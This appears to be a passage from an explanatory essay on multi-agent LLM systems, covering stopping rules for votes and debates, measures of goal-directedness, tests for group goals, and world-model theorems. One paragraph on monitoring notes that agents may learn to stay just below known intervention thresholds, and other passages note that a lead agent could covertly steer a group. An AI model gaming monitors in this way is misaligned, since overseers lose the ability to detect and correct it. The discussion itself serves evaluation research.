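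Using different models often does not reduce *ρ* by much. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that each settled about 82 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached about 91 per cent, but it reached 82.9. On questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Part of that gap presumably comes from including weaker models in the vote, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, on average.

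At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, and the paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. That is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. More capable models may make the problem worse, since studies cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that their errors are more correlated.

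### Stopping when one answer is far enough ahead

A vote with a fixed number of samples wastes some of them when the first few agree. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, a method for stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough. After each observation, the test compares how probable the data so far would be under two hypotheses, and it stops when the ratio of the two probabilities passes an upper or lower threshold.

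In the two-answer example, the hypotheses are that A is right and that B is right. A vote for A is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as probable if A is right as if B is right. Each vote for A therefore multiplies the ratio by 7/3, and each vote for B divides it by 7/3. The ratio depends only on the lead, so 3 votes to 1 gives the same ratio as 12 to 10.

If the two answers start out equally likely, then once one of them leads by *k* votes, the odds that it is right are (7/3)ᵏ to 1. The chance that it is wrong is therefore

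1/(1 + (7/3)ᵏ)

Each sample shifts the lead towards the right answer by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 votes on average. With *k* = 4, the right answer finishes 4 votes ahead in 96.7 per cent of cases and 4 votes behind in the rest. Its average final lead is therefore 3.74 votes, so the average number of samples is 3.74/0.4 = 9.3.

| Lead needed to stop | Error | Average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 |
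| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 14.8 |

A fixed vote needs 19 samples to match the error rate of stopping at a lead of 4. Stopping when either answer has ten votes takes about 14 samples and gives the same error rate as the fixed vote, because the first answer to reach ten has won a majority of 19. This rule is a quorum, as in the horse race account of how colonies choose. The lead rule is the tug of war that lone ants roughly followed. For independent samples, Wald's test needs fewer observations on average than any other test with the same error rates.

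The user first sets the error rates. With a 5 per cent chance of each kind of error, the test stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 or falls to 1/19. A lead of 3 gives a ratio of 12.7, so the program must wait for a lead of 4.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the lead rule separately to each step of a long task, which partly avoids the problem of irreversible actions. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each sample is right nine times in ten and there is one rival answer, a lead of 8 gives more than a 90 per cent chance of completing a million steps without an error, and a lead of 11 does the same for a billion. The method works only if the task divides into small steps and no step contains a trap of the kind described above.

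### Stopping rules for samples

Limited computing power is another reason to stop early. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a vote of fixed size stops once the result can no longer change, which saves model calls. For example, if the leading answer has 9 votes, the next has 2 and only 6 samples remain, no other answer can overtake it.

*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses Wald's test to stop sampling before the result is certain. The program uses only the two most common answers so far. It tests the hypothesis that they are equally common against the hypothesis that the leader gets 50.01 per cent of their combined votes. The paper compares the program with a vote of 40 samples. In the table, AIME is an American mathematics competition, and "effort" is a setting for how long the model reasons.

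| Test and model | Accuracy, 40 samples | Accuracy, ConSol | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, low effort | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini, low effort | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

The savings are large, and accuracy mostly stays about the same. The rise from 70 to 80 per cent is three problems out of thirty. Lee and colleagues attribute it to their program's higher limit of 256 samples, which let it keep sampling on uncertain questions.

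Wald's test takes two error rates, α for declaring a leader when there is none and β for missing a leader that exists. Lee and colleagues set α at 0.05 and β at 0.949976. They chose an unusually high β because the model will probably get a question without a dominant answer wrong anyway, so further sampling is of little use. The upper threshold is then (1 − β)/α = 1.00048. Each vote for the leader multiplies the ratio by 1.0002, so the ratio passes the threshold and the program stops when one answer is three votes ahead.

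This is a sensible rule, but it does not limit errors to 5 per cent. Even if the two answers were equally common, one would get three votes ahead after nine votes on average, and the program would declare it the leader. The rule is also sensitive to its settings, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. Lowering β by 0.00001 raises the required lead by one vote.

A newer method gets more information from each sample. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the probabilities were 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. A vote records only the option picked, whereas the paper's method, ASC-D, uses all four probabilities.

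ASC-D works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets a fraction λ of it on each sample that the leading option will get a higher probability than a rival. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

1 + λ(probability of the leader − probability of the rival)

With λ = 0.5, the sample above multiplies the wealth bet on the second option against the first by 1 + 0.5 × (0.43 − 0.26) = 1.085. If the leader is no more probable than the rival on average, the wealth does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. With four options there are three rivals, so the program waits until the wealth against each one exceeds 60. It averages over many values of λ because the best one is not known in advance.

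If every sample gave those same four probabilities, a rule that used only votes would need about seven times as many samples. In tests on 90 multiple-choice questions with a small open model, ASC-D used between 46.4 and 95.6 per cent fewer samples than the best-known rules based on votes. The largest savings came when the researchers flattened the probabilities so that the top two options were nearly tied. Without flattening, and with a limit of 128 samples, ASC-D certified the same model's most probable answer in 90.8 per cent of runs, compared with 89.3 per cent for the next best rule. The gap was larger with a weaker model, at 56.6 against 37.5 per cent.

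ASC-D is at least 95 per cent likely to identify the option that the model favours. In the first of these tests, that option was correct only about 72 per cent of the time. A stopping rule based on agreement can guarantee a minimum chance of finding the favoured option but not of that option being correct, because the rule uses no information about whether the answer is right.

### Stopping rules for debates

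In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Designers usually fix the number of rounds. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes when to stop as a trade-off between cost and quality. It also notes that agents may agree by coincidence in one round and disagree again in the next.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied Wald's test to debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each round, a judge (also Claude Opus 4.6) scored how closely the agents agreed, from 0 to 1. Morandi used 40 practice questions from each question set to estimate the typical scores for debates that ended in right answers and for those that ended in wrong ones. The program then treated each new score as evidence for a right or wrong answer, and stopped the debate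 when the evidence reached a threshold set for a 5 per cent error rate, or after eight rounds.

| | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one vote without debate | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K, five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K, Wald's test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU, one vote without debate | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU, five fixed rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
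| MMLU, Wald's test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, debates that reached the right answer had an average score of 0.85 and those that reached a wrong one 0.38, so the program could usually stop after one round. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95. The agents agreed just as firmly when they were wrong, so the scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 99.5 per cent of debates ran to the limit. Morandi describes this as failure detection, because an operator can learn from the practice questions beforehand that the judge's score is useless. An operator who heeded that warning would not use the stopping rule, since it doubled the cost.

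No difference in accuracy within either test is statistically reliable, and a single vote of three models did as well as any debate. The practice sample of 40 arithmetic questions was also small. At an error rate of about 1 per cent, it would usually produce no more than one wrong debate, so the estimate of what wrong debates look like is based on very little data.

### What would count as the group setting it

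A person sets the balance in all of these systems by choosing a lead, an error rate or a maximum number of rounds. In Morandi's simulations, tightening both error rates from 5 to 1 per cent added about 0.9 rounds, while loosening them to 20 per cent removed nearly one round and made the test's decisions about 5 points less accurate. The systems take more samples on hard questions, but the evidence they require stays the same. Ant scouts, however, lower the quorum itself in harsh conditions.

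The error rates in Wald's test have to be chosen separately, based on how much harm errors and delays do. If a wrong answer in the two-answer example is as bad as taking 100 more samples, a lead of 4 minimizes the combined harm from errors and sampling. The best lead falls to 2 if a deadline makes each sample five times as bad, and rises to 7 if an error becomes ten times as bad instead. A group could be said to set its own balance if, without being told to, it lowered its threshold when only the deadline tightened and raised it when only the stakes rose.

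Telling agents that 60 seconds remain is information, but telling them to settle for a smaller majority is an instruction, and so is code that lowers the required lead as the deadline approaches. A disposition acquired in training could count as the agents' own adjustment, since scouts presumably owe theirs to natural selection. But it would have to respond to circumstances, and the reward for parallel work in Kimi's training might produce a model that always hurries.

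An experimenter would also have to measure the threshold directly, because time is a poor substitute for it. A program that draws 19 samples at once may finish sooner than one that draws nine in sequence, and a group can finish early simply because the question was easy. Even when a model does respond to urgency, it may not be trading accuracy for speed. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models wrote less when the prompt expressed urgency. Llama 70B, for instance, used 6.5 per cent fewer tokens on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

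Some groups have a balance that no one chose directly. *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making* (Reina, Njougouo and colleagues, 2023) models a leaderless population choosing between two options. Agents advertise the better option more often, and each agent updates its opinion from the others' votes. A parameter α describes how carelessly it does so. At α = 0 an agent adopts the majority view, at α = 1 it copies one vote picked at random, and at much higher values it almost ignores the others.

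When the worse option is 90 per cent as good as the better one, the population always settles on the better option if α, which measures the members' effort, is between 0.9 and about 1.11. Below that range, the population agrees faster but can settle on the worse option if enough agents initially favour it. Above it, the population stays divided. The members' effort thus determines the group's balance between speed and accuracy, and no agent holds a threshold for the group. The paper also finds that sparser connections between agents make the group more accurate but slower.

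Groups of language models also differ in this way. In the simulated juries of *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), the experimenters stopped a discussion after three voting rounds in which no juror changed position. Under this rule, GPT-4o juries averaged 44 to 64 turns, depending on the condition, and Llama 4 Scout juries 60 to 72. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), agents working on a logic puzzle could leave the discussion at any time, and groups talked for 11.4 steps on average. When agents had to stay for at least ten turns, the share of groups that did worse than their members' abilities allowed fell from 39.1 to 31.9 per cent, but the share with harmful conformity rose from 28.1 to 31.8 per cent.

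Groups left to themselves may often stop deliberating too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 2,677 recorded runs in which agents made decisions in a flawed way. In 1,913 of them, the agents agreed too early. But none of these studies changed the deadline or the stakes to see whether the groups would respond.

In the closest experiment, from *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation deducted time for each message as if the agents were speaking at 150 words a minute. When the agents were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they were also told at each turn how much time remained, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. They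 nearly always agreed when the limit was on turns instead of seconds, so they did not lack negotiating skill.

The offers were about equally generous whether or not agents could see the remaining time, but agents that saw it had six times the odds of accepting one. This seems consistent with a threshold that moves with the deadline, though agents were also more likely to accept offers under longer limits, the opposite of what we would expect if they settled for less when hurried. The effect varied between models, and urgent wording sometimes worked better than a countdown. Each agent decided only for itself what to accept, so there was no group threshold to measure.

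Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a group of AI agents adjusts its own threshold for stopping. A test could start from the discussions that agents were free to leave, give every group the same puzzles, vary only the stated time remaining or the penalty for an error, and record how many agents agreed when the group stopped. Groups that set their own balance should stop with less agreement, and make more mistakes, when time is short. The same agents would also need to be tested alone, because if each already settles for less evidence near a deadline, the group's behavior may come from its members.

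## Where evaluators and theorists should look for agency

Most evaluators test one model at a time. To measure how strongly a model pursues a goal, they have to separate wanting an outcome from being able to reach it, the difficulty that Rajcic and Søgaard illustrated with a mouse in a maze. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) address this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by estimating what a model could achieve with its abilities and comparing that with what it does achieve.

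### How much of its ability a model uses

Their measure is

goal-directedness = (model's score − random score) / (score its abilities would allow − random score)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it is weak, and a model that does no better than random behaviour scores 0. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

The tests take place in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. When the model measures a block, the result has a random error of about 10 per cent, so averaging repeated measurements gives a better estimate. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm. In one task, the model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks.

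To find the score that the model's measuring ability would allow, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. A program then adds errors drawn from this record to the true heights in the tower task, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and calculates the height of their tower. The average over 10,000 repetitions is this score. The random score comes from towers of two blocks picked at random.

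Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, such as arranging the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tower task. Models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor arrangement.

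The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, though they remained well below what its abilities would allow.

The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models may use more of their abilities. The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to finish quickly, it may be pursuing that aim very effectively when it stops measuring early.

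### Looking inside the model

A model may also make a wrong move because it misunderstands its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined tests of behaviour with probes of internal states. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square on a grid of open squares and walls, and it could see the whole grid as text.

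The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no reliable difference. When a grid contained a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An observer who assumed that the model's only goal was to reach the goal square would have missed the effect of the keys.

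Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. They conclude that many errors come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

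The evidence for this is suggestive. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit the reconstructed grid by chance. The model's moves as a whole also fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations, but its moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once. It is therefore unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe found to choose its moves.

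### Scoring a group

Evaluators can in principle use Everitt and colleagues' measure to score a group. Suppose, for illustration, that random behaviour solves 20 per cent of a set of tasks, the members' measured abilities would allow 80 per cent, and the group solves 50 per cent. The group's score is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5, so it achieves half of the improvement over random behaviour that its members' abilities would allow.

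Each number in this calculation is harder to obtain for a group than for a single model. Suppose a group of three solves a task if any member does. If one random agent solves 20 per cent of the tasks, three random agents solve 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Using that as the random score lowers the group's result from 0.5 to about 0.04.

The figure of 80 per cent is the biggest problem, because it depends on how well the members could combine their abilities. An evaluator could use the best member's score instead. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) recommends this comparison, after finding that teams of language models did 6.3 to 41.1 per cent worse than they should have even when told which member was the expert. The teams tended to compromise between opinions instead of deferring to the expert. Comparing a team with its best member shows whether the team wastes that member's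 ability, but it misses what a team can add. Lone ants choosing among eight nests did no better than chance, so the best member's score would equal the random score and the bottom of the fraction would be zero, although the colonies chose well.

The evaluator could also test the whole group on small parts of the task, as Everitt and colleagues test a single model, and use the results to estimate what the group should achieve on the full task. This estimate would reflect the members' ability to coordinate. But the method assumes that whoever does the task knows how its parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues found from their models' logs that this was nearly always true. In a pipeline, perhaps no component knows how the parts fit together, so a low score could come from a badly designed handover rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

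The result also depends on who counts as a member of the group. If the three members can consult an outside expert but rarely do, an evaluator who counts the expert as a member might raise the achievable score from 80 to 90 per cent. The group's result then falls from 0.5 to 0.43, although its behaviour is the same. Membership can also change during a test. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be deleted and restarted, copy themselves or create subagents.

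### The same models alone and together

A more direct method is to give the same models the same questions alone and in groups. Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) did this in *MAEBE* with six models from different developers. The models rated their agreement with 90 moral statements on a scale of 1 to 7 and gave a one-sentence reason for each rating. One statement was that a person in a survival situation has a duty to share food equally with a stranger.

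The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, each model answered alone but was still told that it belonged to a group, to keep the prompt wording the same across arrangements. In the second, six agents, running either on one model or on six different ones, took turns in a shared chat for four rounds. In the third, a supervisor talked to each agent separately, passed on summaries of the others' answers and tried to bring them to one answer.

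The agent that spoke first in the shared chat answered much as the same model did alone, so the chat setup itself did not change the answers before the agents interacted. By the end of the discussion, groups running on one model answered reliably differently from that model alone in about two thirds of comparisons. Some groups moved towards the ends of the scale, as if the agents had strengthened one another's opinions. Most of the differences were small, but the samples were large enough to detect them. The clearest exception was Llama on reworded questions.

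When the researchers reversed the statements and the scale, so that the same view should have produced the same number, most models' answers about causing harm for a greater good shifted a great deal, even when each model answered alone. An evaluator looking for a group's moral preference would first need a measure that gives stable results for a single model.

A separate model classified the agents' reasons and found that Claude cited peer pressure in 62.8 per cent of the relevant answers in the shared chat, compared with 0.2 per cent for Gemini. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how a group reaches agreement, even if the two models gave similar answers alone.

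Erisken and colleagues also instructed the supervisor to talk the agents out of their first answers. The share of reasons that cited peer pressure then rose from 28.5 to 43.9 per cent, while deference to the supervisor stayed at about 0.3 per cent. The researchers think the agents were relying more on one another. But the agents saw only the supervisor's summaries of one another's answers, so the pressure may have come from the supervisor. That would fit the view that a lead agent can steer a group without appearing to.

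*MAEBE* measured agents' opinions and gave them no task beyond answering questions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fuller test, because agents that pass their individual evaluations can still fail as a group. Evaluators would let all the agents interact over many rounds in a closed environment, with the software they will use in practice.

This becomes expensive with hundreds of agents. To reduce the cost, Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ask a model to describe a strategy for a game in words and then turn it into code. The code can play against hundreds of other strategies, and evaluators can read it beforehand. In these games, each player gains by being selfish, but everyone loses if all are. When players copied the strategies that earned most, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and badly off. But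 a fixed program presumably cannot be swayed by conversation as a language model can, so this method should miss the kind of peer pressure that Erisken and colleagues found.

### Signs of collective ability

Tomašev and colleagues ask how anyone would notice that a network of agents had reached general ability when no agent in it had. The main sign they propose is that the network, across many fields, routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best teams can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also look at which agents communicate with each other, because a small set that keeps exchanging a lot of information might be turning into what they call an intelligence core.

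A sudden improvement would be more worrying if the network were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that monitors follow trends as well as thresholds, because the change may be gradual. They also warn that agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, and recommend keeping secret the thresholds that trigger an intervention.

These signs of ability would help an evaluator estimate what a group could achieve, but not what it is trying to achieve. For example, agents may exchange a lot of information with a translation service because they all need translations. For a fair comparison, the lone agents also need as much computing as the group.

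### An order of tests

An evaluator who suspects that a group has its own goal could start with tests that rule out the ordinary explanations. Suppose a hotel company uses a swarm of agents to buy supplies and has told them to get good value. A lead agent directs a searcher, a negotiator and a quality checker, and all four write in a shared file of notes. The swarm keeps buying from one supplier, Alder, even when others are cheaper and just as good.

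The evaluator should first decide what belongs to the swarm. For example, the swarm could include the four agents, the program that starts them and the notes, with the suppliers and the hotel staff as its surroundings. Writing this boundary down in advance prevents the evaluator from redrawing it to suit the results. The evaluator can then run four tests.

| Test | Result that favours a goal in the group | Result that favours a goal in the designers, lead agent or members |
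|---|---|---|
| Run each agent alone | No agent favours Alder | At least one agent favours Alder |
| Replace one agent at a time | The swarm still favours Alder, whichever agent is replaced | The preference disappears with one particular agent |
| Tell one agent to favour another supplier | The others work round it and keep buying from Alder | The swarm follows the agent with the new instruction |
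| Impose a deadline | The swarm settles for fewer offers, although no agent does so alone | Each agent also does so alone, or a program sets the number |

An evaluator who runs the agents alone should also give each one the messages and notes that it would see in the swarm. The agents that played the matching game with Q and M were neutral until they had experienced a few failures, so a single question with a blank history would have missed their bias. If an agent favours Alder only after reading the notes, the preference depends on both the agent and the notes.

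The evaluator can check this by clearing the notes. If the swarm then stops favouring Alder, the preference was in the notes. List could treat them as the group's own record of its aims. A defender of the second view would ask who wrote them, and would attribute the goal to the lead agent if it had written them all. If the preference survives both clearing the notes and replacing any one agent, every member may still have it, so the evaluator also needs the results of the first test.

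Replacing an agent can also harm the swarm in ways unrelated to goals. A new negotiator may be worse at its job, so the evaluator should check that the swarm still buys other supplies as well as before. The deadline test concerns the balance between speed and accuracy, and a swarm that ignores deadlines may still have a goal.

The last test compares two predictions about situations the swarm has not met before. For example, the evaluator might remove Alder from the catalogue while leaving its goods on sale through another company, or double Alder's prices. One prediction is that the swarm will buy from Alder by whatever route is open. The other assumes no group goal and is based only on how the agents separately respond to each kind of message, much as Flint and colleagues predicted populations from a table of one model's choices. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which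 the prediction has to hold for every change the model of the group covers.

If the plain prediction is as good as the goal-based one, the group goal explains nothing extra and the second view is the natural one. If the goal-based prediction is clearly better, that supports both the first and third views. The evaluator can partly distinguish these two by looking for a lasting record of the aim, which List requires and Dennett does not. The third view has the most support if two different boundaries or goals predict equally well and no further test separates them.

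None of these tests shows where a goal came from. The company's developers may have rewarded cheap deliveries in training when Alder was the cheapest supplier. A group goal could pass every test and still have begun with a designer's choice.

### What a capable group must know

Theorists have proofs about what a capable agent must contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning that anyone can work out from its behaviour how likely each action is to lead to each result. They treat the environment as a finite set of states and an agent as a rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. The agent needs to succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to *n* stages. The error in each estimated probability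 *P* is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For example, if *P* is one half and the agent does 90 per cent as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 stages and 0.05 for goals with 201 stages.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with a probability that the researcher doesn't know. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can first press a red button, in which case the door must open at most *k* times in the next 20 pulls, or a blue button, in which case the door must open more than *k* times. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely. If the true probability is 0.35, the best agent presses blue for every *k* up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 out of 20 lets the researcher estimate the probability without looking inside the agent.

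Richens and colleagues do not specify how the agent is built, so their proof should also apply to a group that receives a goal and acts on it as one, although this is an inference from their definitions. Suppose two agents have each explored one wing of a building, and they exchange messages before every move. Together they can reach any room, so their joint behaviour must contain a model of the whole building, but neither network contains it. Suppose instead that they recorded what they found in a shared map file, which new agents now use. The model of the building is then in the file, and none of the running networks has learned it.

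The theorem applies to any unit that performs well, so it again matters where we draw the boundary around an agent. For a lead agent, the subagents are part of the environment. If it could reach a wide range of goals through them, its behaviour would have to reveal how likely each subagent is to succeed at each kind of job. The lead agent that Liu and colleagues trained learned something of this sort, since it used the cheap executor more often for some kinds of problem than for others. In a leaderless swarm, the same knowledge might be spread across all the members.

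The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and always responds in the same way to the same history, but each member of a group usually sees only a part, and language models respond partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents that do more than half as well as the best possible one. But the proof uses goals with no time limit, for which the best strategy is to move mostly at random until the right things happen. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if slow success counted for less, so the proof may not cover a group that works to a deadline.

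Richens and colleagues separately prove that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action also need no world model. A component that does one step and stops may therefore need no world model, even if the pipeline it belongs to has one.

Richens and colleagues also reject an older argument for a similar conclusion, the good regulator theorem of 1970. People often summarise it as "anything that controls a system must be a model of it". Richens and colleagues point out that, under the theorem, even a controller that always takes the same action would count as a model. By that standard, almost any group of agents would have a model of its surroundings.

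The newer theorem is about what an agent knows, and it takes the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their method infers the world model from behaviour and the goal. A theorist who knows only how a group behaves has neither the goal nor the world model, so the theorem cannot show that the group has a goal of its own.

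It also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. Planning of this kind may be easier to test for in groups than in single networks. Arghal and colleagues could not redirect their model by changing one layer of its activations, but an experimenter can move a room to the other wing on a group's shared map and see where the agents go.
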